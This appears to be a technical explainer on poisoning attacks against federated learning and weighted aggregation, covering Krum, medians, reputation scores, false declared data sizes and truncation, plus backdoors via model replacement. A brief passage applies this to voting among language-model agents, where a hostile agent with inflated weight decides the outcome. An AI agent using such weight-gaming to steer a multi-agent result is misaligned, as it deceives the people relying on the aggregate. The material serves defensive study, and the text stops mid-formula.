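# Reputation and aggregation weights as attack surfaces in defences against poisoned inputs

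## Poisoned contributions and the defences that weigh them

Many computer systems combine contributions from unvetted people or machines into one result. Phones jointly train the model that suggests the next word on a keyboard, shoppers' ratings are combined into a seller's star rating, and a program merges several AI agents' answers to the same question. Some contributors will be faulty and a few may be hostile. Designers therefore often give each contributor a weight, a number that determines how much its contribution counts. This gives attackers a reason to target the weights, because a defence that gives a high weight to the wrong contributor amplifies whatever that contributor sends.

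Most research on such attacks concerns federated learning, in which many devices or organisations (the clients) train one model together without sharing their data.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging. One round goes like this:

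1. A central server picks a random set of clients and sends them the current model, a long list of numbers (parameters) written $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually in several passes, and ends up with a slightly different model $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The client sends its result back. The difference from the model it received, $u_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, is the client's update.
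4. The server averages the results, with weights proportional to the number of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, u_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples held by all clients in the round, so a client with 600 examples counts six times as much as a client with 100. The formula in step 4 is the aggregation rule. Its weights are chosen so that, if every client took part and made just one training step, the average would equal the step the server would have taken on the pooled data. They do not measure trust. McMahan and colleagues put clients that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work.

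A single corrupted update can move an average to any value. Suppose a model has one parameter and four clients hold equal amounts of data. The three honest clients send updates of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The fourth can make the average −10 by sending −43, since (3 − 43)/4 = −10.

Giving the fourth client a smaller weight doesn't help. If the server cuts it to 1% and splits the rest equally among the honest clients, the attacker sends −1,099 and the average is −10 again. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general case in one line. Let the rule be any sum $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ of the participants' vectors with fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, and let $U$ be the vector the attacker wants as the outcome. The attacker, participant $n$, sends

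$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

and the sum comes out as exactly $U$. The server could set $\lambda_n$ to zero, but for that it has to know which participant is the attacker. So a weight protects the result only if the server also limits the size of what a participant may send, or if the weight can drop to zero when the contribution looks wrong.

The median does the second of these implicitly. With the four updates above it is 0.9 (the midpoint of 0.8 and 1.0), and no number the fourth client sends can push it below 0.9 or above 1.1. For a real model, the server takes the median of each parameter separately, as Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) describe in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. The median loses some accuracy when nobody attacks, since honest clients with unusual data lose influence too. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr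 and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared rules on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 1,000 clients and uneven data. The plain average reached 86.6% accuracy and the median 84.2%. They report that deployed applications at that time used only the plain average.

### What poisoning is and what it is for

Poisoning means contributing corrupted data, updates or answers to damage or steer the result. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates data poisoning, where the attacker inserts or alters training examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. In federated learning, model poisoning means sending a false update, like the −43 above.

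The theory uses the broader notion of a Byzantine participant, which may send anything, through fault or malice. Blanchard and colleagues count stalled processes and biased data among the causes, and *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) treats even a machine that sends nothing as Byzantine. This breadth is useful because a guarantee against arbitrary behaviour covers every attacker within its assumptions, including those nobody has thought of yet.

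Some attackers just want to make a model worse, and a competitor might be satisfied with a small drop in accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a provider whose model reaches about 80% accuracy, when it could have reached 85%, has no benchmark to reveal the loss.

Other attackers want a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave on inputs they choose while it works normally otherwise. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to label cars with a racing stripe as birds. This kind of backdoor doesn't require control over the test inputs, unlike backdoors as NIST describes them, because cars with racing stripes already appear in ordinary inputs. In their method, model replacement, the attacker scales up its update so that the average becomes a model it has prepared. A single attacker achieved 100% accuracy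 on the backdoor task in a single round.

It is less clear how long such a backdoor lasts. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) states that model replacement is less realistic in practical systems and that a single client's backdoor may fade as later rounds overwrite it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their backdoor survived for many rounds, and that an attacker controlling under 1% of the participants could maintain it.

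A third motive is to benefit without doing the work, with no wish to harm the model. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, note that every client receives the same finished model however much data or computing it contributes, which tempts clients to be lazy. If the system also pays clients according to their measured contribution, a high weight earns money, so a client that did no work has a reason to fake one.

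### The same structure among language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can act, such as by browsing the web or running commands. Suppose five agents answer a multiple-choice question and a program takes a vote. The agents are participants, their answers are contributions, and the vote is an aggregation rule. Four honest agents answer B, and the fifth, which an attacker controls, answers C. If the votes have equal weight, C loses four to one. If the program instead weights votes by some measure of credibility, and the fifth agent has gained a weight of 5 while the others have 1 each, its vote outweighs the other four combined and decides the answer.

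Unlike an update in federated learning, an answer on a ballot has no size, so the attacker can't do the equivalent of sending −1,099. Unless it can persuade the other agents, its only influence is the weight of its vote. But if agents return numbers, such as forecasts or essay scores, and the program averages them, an attacker can shift the plain mean with an extreme value, just as in federated learning.

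### Repairs, and the evidence they use

Besides the median, four defences recur in the literature. Trimming drops the highest and lowest few values of each parameter and averages the rest. Selection keeps whole updates that lie close to the others and discards the rest, as in Blanchard and colleagues' Krum rule. A trust score turns some property of the current contribution into a weight. FLTrust, for example, compares each update with one the server computes on its own small, clean dataset, called the root dataset. Reputation carries a score from round to round, so a participant's record affects its current weight.

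All of these defences assign weights, if zero counts as a weight, and they base each weight on some evidence about the participant. It matters a good deal who supplies that evidence.

| Evidence | How it becomes a weight | Who can influence it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration | The participant reports a fact about itself, such as its number of examples | The participant alone |
| Distance from the others | Contributions near the bulk count, outliers count less or not at all | Everyone in the round |
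| Agreement with a reference | The server compares the contribution with one it trusts | The participant, and whoever can taint the reference |
| Measured contribution | The server tests how much the result improves when it includes the contribution | The participant, the other contributors, and whoever can taint the test data |
| Past behaviour | The server accumulates earlier scores | The participant, over time |
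| Others' ratings | Participants score one another | Every participant who rates |

Shi and colleagues observe that in federated averaging, the server cannot effectively check how much data a client holds, because the system's purpose is to keep that data private. They recommend that designers also use evidence about model quality, computing resources and past behaviour. The added evidence makes it harder for a client to keep up a lie, but a client could also try to fake each new measure.

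Most of the other rows require seeing individual contributions, which federated systems don't always allow. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress that secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, shows the server only the combined update. A server that uses it cannot take a median or compare one client with another, so it can rely only on declarations and information from outside the training process. The whole table also rests on the assumption that each participant is a separate party, which fails in a Sybil attack, where one attacker takes part under many identities.

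### Three directions of attack

A group's influence on a weighted average depends on its weight share, the fraction of the total weight it holds. If ten participants each have weight 1 and an attacker controls two of them, the attacker's share is 20%. It can increase that share to half either by raising its own two weights to 4 each, which gives 8/16, or by getting the eight honest weights cut to 1/4 each, which gives 2/4. A monitor that looks only for suspiciously high scores will therefore miss attacks that lower honest weights. These attacks may even be easier where honest clients hold uneven data, because some of those clients already look like outliers. Where participants rate each other, the attacker can give honest participants false bad ratings, which is known as badmouthing.

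An attacker can also corrupt the evidence itself, so that the server computes the wrong weights even though it follows its procedure correctly. Blanchard and colleagues give an example in which the server selects the one update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose the honest clients send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 as before, and the attacker now controls two clients, which send −43 and −10. The mean of all five numbers is −10, and an update equal to the mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances. The server therefore picks −10, whose sum is 1,452, over the best honest update, whose sum is 2,035.

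The client that sent −43 got weight zero. It did its work anyway, by moving the centre from which the rule measured everyone else. Throwing out a bad contribution is therefore not enough if it has already entered the calculation of the weights. (Krum's answer is to score each update only by its distance to its nearest neighbours, so that remote values drop out of the sum.)

### What the attacker knows and controls

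The attacker in the four-client example had to know that the honest updates summed to 3 to hit −10 exactly. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attacker has this knowledge, knows the aggregation rule, and can coordinate its clients. Fang and colleagues call this full knowledge and treat it as an upper bound on the threat. In their partial-knowledge setting, the attacker sees only the data and models on the clients it controls. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) assumes an attacker with still less knowledge, who doesn't know how many honest clients there are and uses the loss on its own clients as a stand-in.

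An attacker who wants only to do crude damage doesn't need precise knowledge, since guessing 2.7 instead of 3 still gives −9.925. Precision matters when the update has to get past a filter, and so does knowledge of the aggregation rule. *XFED* (2026), a paper on poisoning without collusion, distinguishes attacks that target a particular aggregation rule from attacks that don't depend on one. *FedReview* (2024), which presents a defence in which clients review one another's updates, considers both attackers who ignore the defence and adaptive attackers, who design around it. The adaptive attack is the more informative test. Fang and colleagues note that a provider may publish its rule for transparency, and they found that updates crafted against one rule could also damage others, so secrecy is weak protection.

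Attackers also differ in how much they control. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls the compromised device. This attacker chooses the training data, alters the training procedure, edits the result before sending it, and can change tactics every round, but cannot control the aggregation rule or the honest participants' training. An attacker who can only feed bad data to an honest training program is weaker, because the program limits the updates that data can produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient in either variable is always 0 or 1. No choice of data can make that gradient 50, but an attacker who forges the update can put any number in it.

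Papers also differ in the share of participants they assume the attacker controls. Fang and colleagues allow any share under half, and FedReview assumes 20% by default. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such figures unrealistic for large deployments, since a quarter of the installations of Google's keyboard app would be 250 million devices. They put the practical ceiling at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. With plain averaging, accuracy on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, fell from 83.4% to 81.4% under data poisoning at that level and to 73.4% under model poisoning. The model still learned, contrary to what the one-line proof might suggest. This is presumably partly because their server samples at most 50 clients a round, so an attacker with 0.01% of the population is absent from more than 99% of rounds, and honest clients can repair the damage in between.

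That reassurance applies only to general damage. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 50% backdoor accuracy in a word-prediction task with 8 compromised participants out of 80,000, or exactly 0.01%, whereas data poisoning needed 400. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the provider has already dealt with fake accounts, and they base much of their case on the cost of devices and of running malicious code on them undetected.

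Client sampling can also help the attacker. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, show that when the server draws few clients per round, Byzantine clients are likely to form a majority in some round, and even a robust aggregation rule then gives no guarantee. If 20% of a large client population is Byzantine and the server draws five clients per round, the chance of a Byzantine majority is about 6% in any one round, and the chance of at least one in a hundred rounds is over 99%.

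All these percentages are shares of clients, but federated averaging weights each client by the number of examples it reports. An attacker with 1% of the clients therefore holds more than 1% of the weight if those clients each report more examples than the others do.

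## How weight becomes influence: the case of self-declared data sizes

How much influence a larger weight buys follows from one line of algebra. Suppose the attackers together hold weight share $W$. Let $a$ be the weighted average of what they send, and $h$ the weighted average of what the honest participants send. The server's result is then

$$(1-W)\,h + W a = h + W(a-h)$$

Without the attackers, the result would have been the honest average $h$. Attackers who hold a share $W$ of the total weight and send the value $a$ move the result by $W$ times the distance between $a$ and $h$. For example, attackers with a fifth of the weight who send a value 10 units from $h$ shift the result by 2 units.

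Take ten clients, two of them attackers, and suppose the server gives both attackers one trust score and all eight honest clients another.

| Attackers' score | Honest clients' score | Attackers' weight share $W$ | Shift if $a$ is 10 units from $h$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2/6.6 = 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 1.9/5.1 = 0.37 | 3.7 |

When the attackers score 0.1 and the honest clients 0.8, the attackers have less than a sixth of the influence that equal weights would give them. When the attackers score 0.95 and the honest clients 0.4, the attackers have nearly twice as much influence as under equal weights. Most of the increase comes from the fall in the honest clients' scores. If those had stayed at 0.8, the attackers' share would have been only 0.23.

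Only the ratio of the scores matters, because $W/(1-W)$ equals 2/8 times the attackers' average score divided by the honest average. Weighting therefore does worse than equal weights exactly when the attackers' average score is higher than the honest average.

The formula describes averages, but weight share plays a similar role for more robust rules. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) calls an aggregation rule robust if its expected squared distance from the honest average stays below $c\,\delta\rho^2$, where $\delta$ is the fraction of participants that are Byzantine, $\rho$ measures how much honest contributions differ from one another, and $c$ is a constant. The permitted error grows with $\delta$, and it doesn't shrink to zero however many participants join. *Weight for Robustness* (2025) extends the definition to rules that weight their inputs by replacing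 the fraction of participants with the Byzantine share of the total weight. A server that uses such a rule is therefore at risk if attackers hold a large share of the weight, even if there are few of them.

### Why a weighting scheme can do more harm than good

The case against trusting weights has four premises:

1. A participant's weight multiplies the effect of what it sends.
2. The server computes the weight from evidence that participants supply or can influence.
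3. The attacker can learn how the server computes it.
4. Nothing limits the weight share that the attackers can reach.

If all of these premises hold, attackers can raise their share of the total weight above their share of the headcount, and the worst case is worse than with equal weights. This conclusion covers only the worst case, so the scheme may still help on most days. Each premise has a standard objection, but none completely refutes the argument.

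The usual reply to the claim that weight multiplies effect is clipping, in which the server shrinks every update longer than some limit $C$ to length $C$, so nobody can send the equivalent of −1,099. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025), a reputation scheme for federated learning, sets the limit to the median length of the updates in the round. After clipping, $a$ and $h$ both have length at most $C$, so the attackers can move the result by at most $2CW$.

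That helps because it caps the damage, but the cap is still proportional to $W$. Suppose the honest updates partly cancel out, so that their average has length $C/2$, and the attackers send updates of length $C$ in the opposite direction. The result then advances in the honest direction by $(1-W)C/2 - WC = C(1-3W)/2$. With equal weights ($W = 0.20$), this is $0.2C$, so the model still improves, but at 40% of its normal speed. With the bad scores from the table ($W = 0.37$), it is about $-0.06C$, so the model gets worse even though the attackers' updates are of ordinary size.

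A designer can also look for evidence that participants cannot fake. *OPFL* (2026) proposes that each client commit to its private data and its gradient. A verifier can then replay the prescribed computation and check that the result matches the committed gradient within a tolerance. This catches clients that skip the work, reuse old gradients or make up numbers. It probably would not catch a client that commits to mislabelled data and then trains on it as prescribed, since the replay would reproduce the same harmful gradient.

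Combining evidence from the client with evidence from elsewhere can also work. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) presents a rule that adjusts weights during training using both the loss a client reports and how well its update aligns with the aggregate. In one experiment, 200 clients, 40% of them attackers, trained on the MNIST set of handwritten digits. The attackers sent roughly the reverse of their true gradients and reported losses up to one standard deviation below the honest mean. Their average weight still fell from 0.005 to below 0.0001. Reporting false losses only delayed the drop from about round 22 to about round 28.

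So the second premise can fail, since these attackers lost their weight even though they controlled one input to it. But they reversed their gradients, which makes an update about as misaligned as it can be, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who accept slower damage in return for better alignment.

The objection that attackers may not know the rule is weaker, since Fang and colleagues found that updates crafted against one rule can also damage others. *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient* (2023) makes the usual assumption that attackers know the rule, and a designer who drops this third premise is relying on them not to find out. Attackers can sometimes infer even information that the server never publishes. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out that a model hardly changes between rounds when it has nearly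 finished training, so a malicious client can subtract its own contribution from the previous global model to get a fairly good estimate of the others' weighted sum.

Some schemes take the bet openly. In *Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), the server calculates each user's weight from encrypted data and an encrypted model. The paper assumes that users will submit their true data and models for this calculation, because they don't know how to alter them to get a larger weight. (It does count as a threat that a user might decrypt its weight and then publish a larger one.)

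The most direct reply is to cap the share, which makes the fourth premise false by construction. Robust aggregation does not do this on its own. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Zhao, Yu and Wan, 2023) presents a rule for clients with unequal amounts of data. Each update pulls the result towards itself with a force that grows with distance up to a threshold $T_i$ and then stays constant. An honest client's update should fall within a distance of the true gradient that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_i}$, where $n_i$ is the client's number of examples, so the rule gives clients with more data a tighter threshold.

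A client can still gain influence under this rule by overstating its data size. The maximum pull of client $i$ is $n_i T_i$. The rule sets $T_i = T_0 + M/\sqrt{n_i}$, where $T_0$ and $M$ are constants, so the maximum pull is $n_i T_0 + M\sqrt{n_i}$, which keeps growing with $n_i$. The rule's guarantee therefore requires that Byzantine clients make up a small fraction of all clients and hold a small fraction of all samples. A server that learns the sizes from the clients cannot ensure the second condition.

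### What weighting does achieve

Weights are still useful against clients that don't adapt to the scoring rule. If a phone with a broken sensor regularly sends bad updates, its score falls and stays down, which puts the server in the situation described in the second row of the table. The same happens with attackers who use a stock attack and never adjust it.

Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the use of reputation to select training nodes in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, a decentralised federated learning system. One in five candidate nodes was unreliable, with a 40% chance of submitting incorrect gradients. When the system picked nodes at random, 71.8% of rounds succeeded, meaning that they finished and produced an accepted model no worse than the one before. When it used reputation to help pick them, 91.9% did. This was 8.8 points higher than when it selected on capability alone, so part of the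 gain over random selection comes from choosing better hardware. The unreliable nodes failed at random and did not try to protect their reputation scores, so these results measure protection against faults, not deliberate attacks.

Suppose a weighting scheme's scores are right with probability $p$, which gives the second row of the table, and wrong otherwise, which gives the third. The attackers' average share is then about $0.37 - 0.34p$, which is below the 0.20 of equal weights when $p$ is greater than one half. That threshold is easy to meet when failures are accidental. But when an attacker can choose when to strike and how to appear beforehand, $p$ depends on those choices as well as on the scheme.

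### Declaring ten million examples

The number of examples a client reports is the simplest basis for a weight. In plain federated averaging, this number satisfies all four premises: it multiplies the update, only the client supplies it, the formula is public, and it has no upper limit.

In *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020) tested the effect of attackers overstating how much data they hold. They divided MNIST's 60,000 training images very unevenly among 100 clients. In one run, a single attacker declared 10 million examples, which gave it over 99% of the weight. In another, ten attackers declared 1 million each, for the same combined share. The attackers either sent back the negative of the server's current model or trained normally on false labels, with each digit $y$ relabelled as $9-y$. The researchers also ran the negation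 attack on a text task, predicting the next character in Shakespeare's works, with one client per speaker.

Replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean did not help. An ordinary median limits any one participant's influence, but a weighted median is the value with half the total weight on either side, so a client with 99% of the weight sets it alone. When the server trusted the declared sizes, the robust rules' accuracy fell below random guessing. According to Portnoy and colleagues, earlier work on robust aggregation had either ignored differences in data size or assumed that the server knew the true sizes.

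The server could ignore the declared sizes and weight everyone equally, but this lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. In the experiments, accuracy fell most with the median, because the unweighted median is far from the properly weighted mean when data sizes are very uneven.

### Truncating the declared sizes

Their remedy is to truncate. The server replaces each declared size $n_k$ with $\min(n_k, U)$ for some cap $U$, and uses the truncated sizes as weights. To choose the cap, the server needs two numbers: $\alpha$, the largest fraction of clients it believes could be attackers, and $\alpha^*$, the largest weight share it is willing to let them have. It then takes the largest $U$ for which

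$$\frac{\text{sum of the largest } \alpha K \text{ values of } \min(n_k, U)}{\text{sum of all } K \text{ values of } \min(n_k, U)} \le \alpha^*$$

where $K$ is the number of clients. The guarantee follows directly. If no group of $\alpha K$ clients holds more than $\alpha^*$ of the weight, then the attackers don't either, whatever they declared. Among all adjustments that meet this condition, truncation also changes the declared sizes least in total. With a very large population, the server can test a cap on a random sample of the sizes and still meet the condition with high probability.

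Here is a small case. Eight honest clients hold 50, 100, 100, 150, 200, 300, 400 and 700 examples, or 2,000 in all. Two attackers declare a million each, which would give them 99.9% of the weight. The server assumes that up to 20% of clients may be attackers. If it allows them 40% of the weight, the cap comes out at 650. The attackers then count for 1,300 out of 3,250, which is exactly 40%, and the only honest client affected is the largest, which drops from 700 to 650. Stricter limits cost more:

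| Weight share allowed to attackers ($\alpha^*$) | Cap $U$ | Largest honest client's share of the honest weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | none | 35% |
| 40% | 650 | 33% |
| 25% | 200 | 17% |
| 20% | 50 | 12.5% |

At 20% every client has the same weight, so the limit can't go any lower. Lowering the truncation limit moves the weights from the declared sizes towards equal weights.

The attackers' lie also raises the cap. If the two attackers had truthfully declared 100 examples each, a 40% limit would have given a cap of 366. By falsely declaring millions, they raised it to 650, because the largest honest clients stand out less when two more clients appear to be huge. The guarantee still holds, because the server checks the condition on the declared numbers, including the false ones. But the two attackers, who may have no data at all, get twice the influence they would have under equal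 weights.

Truncation needs to be combined with a robust aggregation rule. Portnoy and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10% and $\alpha^*$ to 50%. With the median or the trimmed mean, training stayed stable even when 10% of the clients attacked, and accuracy without an attack was on par with using the full declared sizes. With the plain mean under the same attack, truncation sometimes did slightly worse than ignoring sizes. The influence formula predicts this, because attackers who make up 10% of the clients could hold close to half the weight.

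The other drawback is that the server trains towards a slightly different goal. Clients above the cap lose influence over the model and clients below it gain some, though the gap between the two goals closes as the cap rises. If large clients hold a kind of data that small ones lack, the model will learn it less well. However, Portnoy and colleagues note in a 2021 workshop version of the paper that a known bound on the speed of federated averaging gets worse as the ratio between the largest and smallest client grows, so truncation might sometimes speed up training. An operator with no good estimate of $\alpha$ can plot the cap against it, but must still judge which point on the curve to choose.

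### Lies that stay under the cap

A malicious client can gain influence without declaring an implausibly large dataset. *UA-FedRec* (2022) describes an attack on federated news recommendation in which malicious clients report the average data size plus up to four standard deviations. Sizes vary so much among news readers that these claims look normal. In one of the paper's two datasets, honest clients have 3.14 examples on average with a standard deviation of 3.00, so an attacker can claim 15, almost five times the average but well below the honest maximum of 62. In the other, an attacker can claim 204 against an average of 23 and an honest maximum of 691. If 1% of clients claim 15 examples in the first dataset, they hold about 4.6% of the weight, and a cap on declared sizes would have to be very tight to affect them.

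Shi and colleagues distinguish two ways attackers can lie about the size of their data. They can claim far more than anyone else, or claim a normal amount while holding hardly any. The paper tests only the second lie, because Shi and colleagues consider it harder to detect. The weight attack, as they call it, involves no false labels or forged updates. The attackers train as instructed on the little data they have, but misreport how much that is.

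The experiment used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, all of which took part in every round. Honest clients held 2,500 images each and attackers held 100, but all updates got equal weight because the attackers misreported their data sizes. With 8 attackers holding 800 of the 30,800 images, truthful reporting would have given them 2.6% of the weight instead of 40%.

The defences included Multi-Krum, which averages the updates closest to their neighbours, and FABA, which discards updates far from the mean. With 40% attackers, the weight attack cut accuracy under both by about 20%. Two standard attacks, flipping the labels of the training data and multiplying the update by −4, cut it by only 2% to 5%. The defences also included the median and Zeno, which scores each update on a small validation set held by the server. With 30% attackers, accuracy was still about 52% under the median and Zeno but had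 already fallen significantly under Multi-Krum and FABA.

Most of the 20% loss in accuracy probably comes from the attackers' updates being trained on so few images, although the attack also reduces the total amount of data. With 8 clients holding 100 images each, the system has 38% fewer images than in the run without attackers. But if Multi-Krum and FABA excluded the flipped updates in the other attacks, they were left with only the 12 honest clients' 30,000 images, and the model lost only a few per cent. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to both rules' tendency to exclude updates that lie far from most of the others. A client that trains on 100 images takes few steps and presumably ends up close to where it started, so the eight attackers' updates may well form a tight cluster that looks legitimate under both rules.

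The runs with 10 attackers among 20 clients deserve less attention, despite their dramatic results, because they test the rules outside their stated limits. Multi-Krum and FABA failed to converge in these runs and ended at about 20% accuracy on a ten-class task. Shi and colleagues' own comparison of defences lists both rules, and the median, as suited to less than 50% attackers. When honest and malicious clients are equal in number, a rule can tell them apart only by luck. The runs with 30% and 40% attackers do count against the rules, but they cover a single dataset. The researchers shuffled it and distributed it at random, so honest clients resembled one another more than they usually would.

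The experiment also shows a limit of truncation. The attackers declared the same data size as everyone else, so any cap that lowered their declared size would have lowered every honest client's equally. Ignoring declared sizes would not have helped either, because the attackers wanted equal weights. Portnoy and colleagues' guarantee remains true here, since 40% of the clients hold 40% of the weight, but it does not cover whether a client has done work that justifies its weight.

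### Reputation multiplied by declared size

Two recent schemes that track each client's behaviour over many rounds still weight clients partly by declared data size. Younesi and colleagues give client $i$ a weight proportional to $R_i n_i$, its reputation times its number of samples. Jia and colleagues use the same product and present it as a replacement for federated averaging's purely size-based weight.

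With a product, a client can make up in one factor what it lacks in the other. Say an attacker has a reputation of 0.3 and honest clients have 0.9. If the attacker triples its declared size, it has the same weight as an honest client. If it multiplies the size by ten, it has 3.3 times as much. With two attackers among ten clients of equal true size, the attackers' weight share goes like this:

| Declared size of attackers | Weight share |
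| --- | --- |
| True size | 7.7% |
| 3 times true size | 20% |
| 10 times true size | 45% |

The reputation system may have judged both attackers correctly in every round, and they still have nearly half the weight.

Two features of FLARE reduce the effect of a false data size. It gives zero weight to any client whose reputation falls below half of an adaptive threshold, whatever size the client declares, and it clips updates, as described above. To benefit from overstating its data size, an attacker must therefore keep at least a mediocre reputation and send updates of normal length, which rules out the crudest attacks. Neither feature limits the declared size $n_i$. The threat model of Younesi and colleagues covers arbitrary updates, corrupted labels, alternating behaviour and imitation of honest statistics, but not false sample counts.

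The OpenCLAW-Nexus experiments could not have exposed the problem because every training node held exactly 225 examples. The sizes therefore cancel out of the formula, and the results measure the effect of reputation alone. The system does send nodes small test tasks, such as a ten-second computation on the graphics processor, to confirm the hardware they advertise. The profiles that these tasks check list hardware, installed models, specialisms and current load, but not the number of training examples, which directly multiplies a node's influence on the model.

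The simplest repair is to truncate $n_i$ before multiplying it by the reputation $R_i$. But capping the size alone doesn't preserve Portnoy and colleagues' guarantee, because attackers with high reputations could still exceed the permitted share. The server would have to apply the condition to the products $R_i n_i$.

### Estimating the size from the update

The other option is to find out how much data a client really used. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) try to infer this from the training itself in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*. They first show that even a modest lie can reduce accuracy. In their setup, the server draws 10 of 100 clients per round, and one client always reports three times its true amount of data. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, this lowered accuracy by 2.58% under federated averaging and by 3.2% to 3.79% under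 three other training methods. If all ten clients in a round had equal amounts of data, the lie would raise the client's share of the weight from 10% to 25%.

FedDua estimates how many examples a client trained on from how much the client changed the model. A client processes its data in batches and changes the model a little after each one, so the total change over one pass through the data is roughly the number of batches times the learning rate times the average gradient. Dividing the total change by the learning rate and the average gradient therefore gives the number of batches, and multiplying that by the batch size gives the number of examples. If a single parameter moved by 10, with a learning rate of 0.1 and an average gradient of 2, the client ran about 50 batches. At 50 examples per batch, that makes about 2,500 examples.

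Real models have many parameters, and successive gradients point in different directions, so the plain division can be far off. FedDua corrects the result with an adjustment factor, which a small additional network on the client learns to predict. The client sends this factor to the server with its gradient. The server has already learned how the factor is usually distributed by training on its own. If a client's factor does not fit that distribution, the server warns the client, uses the estimated size instead of the declared one, and can exclude a client that keeps lying. In the experiments, accuracy with one dishonest client stayed nearly the same as with none, and the method added under 10% to clients' computation.

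This check is weak because the client supplies the total change, the average gradient and the adjustment factor, so the server is only comparing the client's count with three other values it reported. The check catches a client that falsifies only its count, as the dishonest client in the experiments did. A client that reports a third of its true average gradient would triple the estimate, and only the comparison with the usual distribution of the factor could expose it. Wu and colleagues observed that this distribution keeps a similar shape across different amounts of data, which helps the server but also lets an attacker work out what a plausible factor looks like.

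Even a correct estimate counts only batches, regardless of what they contain. A client with 100 images could use 25 copies of each and run as many batches as a client with 2,500 different images. Replaying the computation, as *OPFL* proposes, would confirm that the client trained on 2,500 items, but not that they were as useful as 2,500 different ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method addresses only the quantity of data and leave its quality to future work.

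## Rules that keep some updates and drop others

A server that doesn't trust what clients declare can judge them by their updates alone. Selection rules compare the updates with one another, keep those that resemble the rest and drop the others. Each update gets a weight of zero or one, so an attacker only needs the server to keep its update, and gains nothing more from a better score. If the rule keeps a single update and the attacker sent it, the attacker's weight share is 1 for that round.

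### Krum and the trimmed mean

Krum keeps one update. Suppose the server receives $n$ updates and assumes that at most $f$ of them are Byzantine. It gives each update $V_i$ the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{i\to j}\|V_i-V_j\|^2$$

where $i\to j$ means that $V_j$ is one of the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $V_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the result. The rule needs $n \ge 2f+3$. Multi-Krum sets Krum's choice aside, runs Krum again on what remains, and averages the updates it has collected after enough repetitions.

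The trimmed mean sorts the $n$ values for each parameter separately, removes the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest, and averages the rest. A client can therefore have a weight of 1 for one parameter and 0 for the next.

With seven clients, two of them attackers ($n=7$, $f=2$), each Krum score is the sum of three squared distances. The honest clients' updates have a mean of 1.02.

| Client | Crude attack: update | Krum score | Hidden attack: update | Krum score |
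| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.015 |
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.8 | 0.015 |
| Honest | 1.0 | **0.17** | 1.0 | 0.143 |
| Honest | 1.2 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Honest | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Attacker | −10 | 352 | 0.75 | **0.005** |
| Attacker | −43 | 4,917 | 0.75 | **0.005** |

Against the crude attack, Krum picks 1.0, which is nearly perfect. When both attackers send 0.75, their updates are identical and have nearby honest updates on either side, so Krum picks 0.75.

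The trimmed mean gives 0.83 under the crude attack and 0.85 under the hidden one, so hiding doesn't help the attacker. But 0.83 is still well below 1.02, because the rule removes the two absurd values as low outliers and the honest 1.2 and 1.4 as high ones. Another version of the trimmed mean keeps the $n-2f$ values nearest the median. Hiding does help the attacker against this version, lowering the result from 0.83 to 0.77.

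Both rules assume that attackers are a minority and that honest updates lie close together. Blanchard and colleagues proved Krum's guarantee by noting that if it picks an attacker's update, that update scored no worse than any honest one. The bound on that update's distance from the true gradient therefore depends only on how far apart the honest updates are, and it loosens as they spread out.

*How* close they have to be is rather startling. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) restates the condition in the proof. With $h=n-f$ honest clients, it amounts to

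$$\|g\|^2 > 2\sigma^2\left(h+\frac{f\,\big(h-2+f(h-1)\big)}{h-f-2}\right)$$

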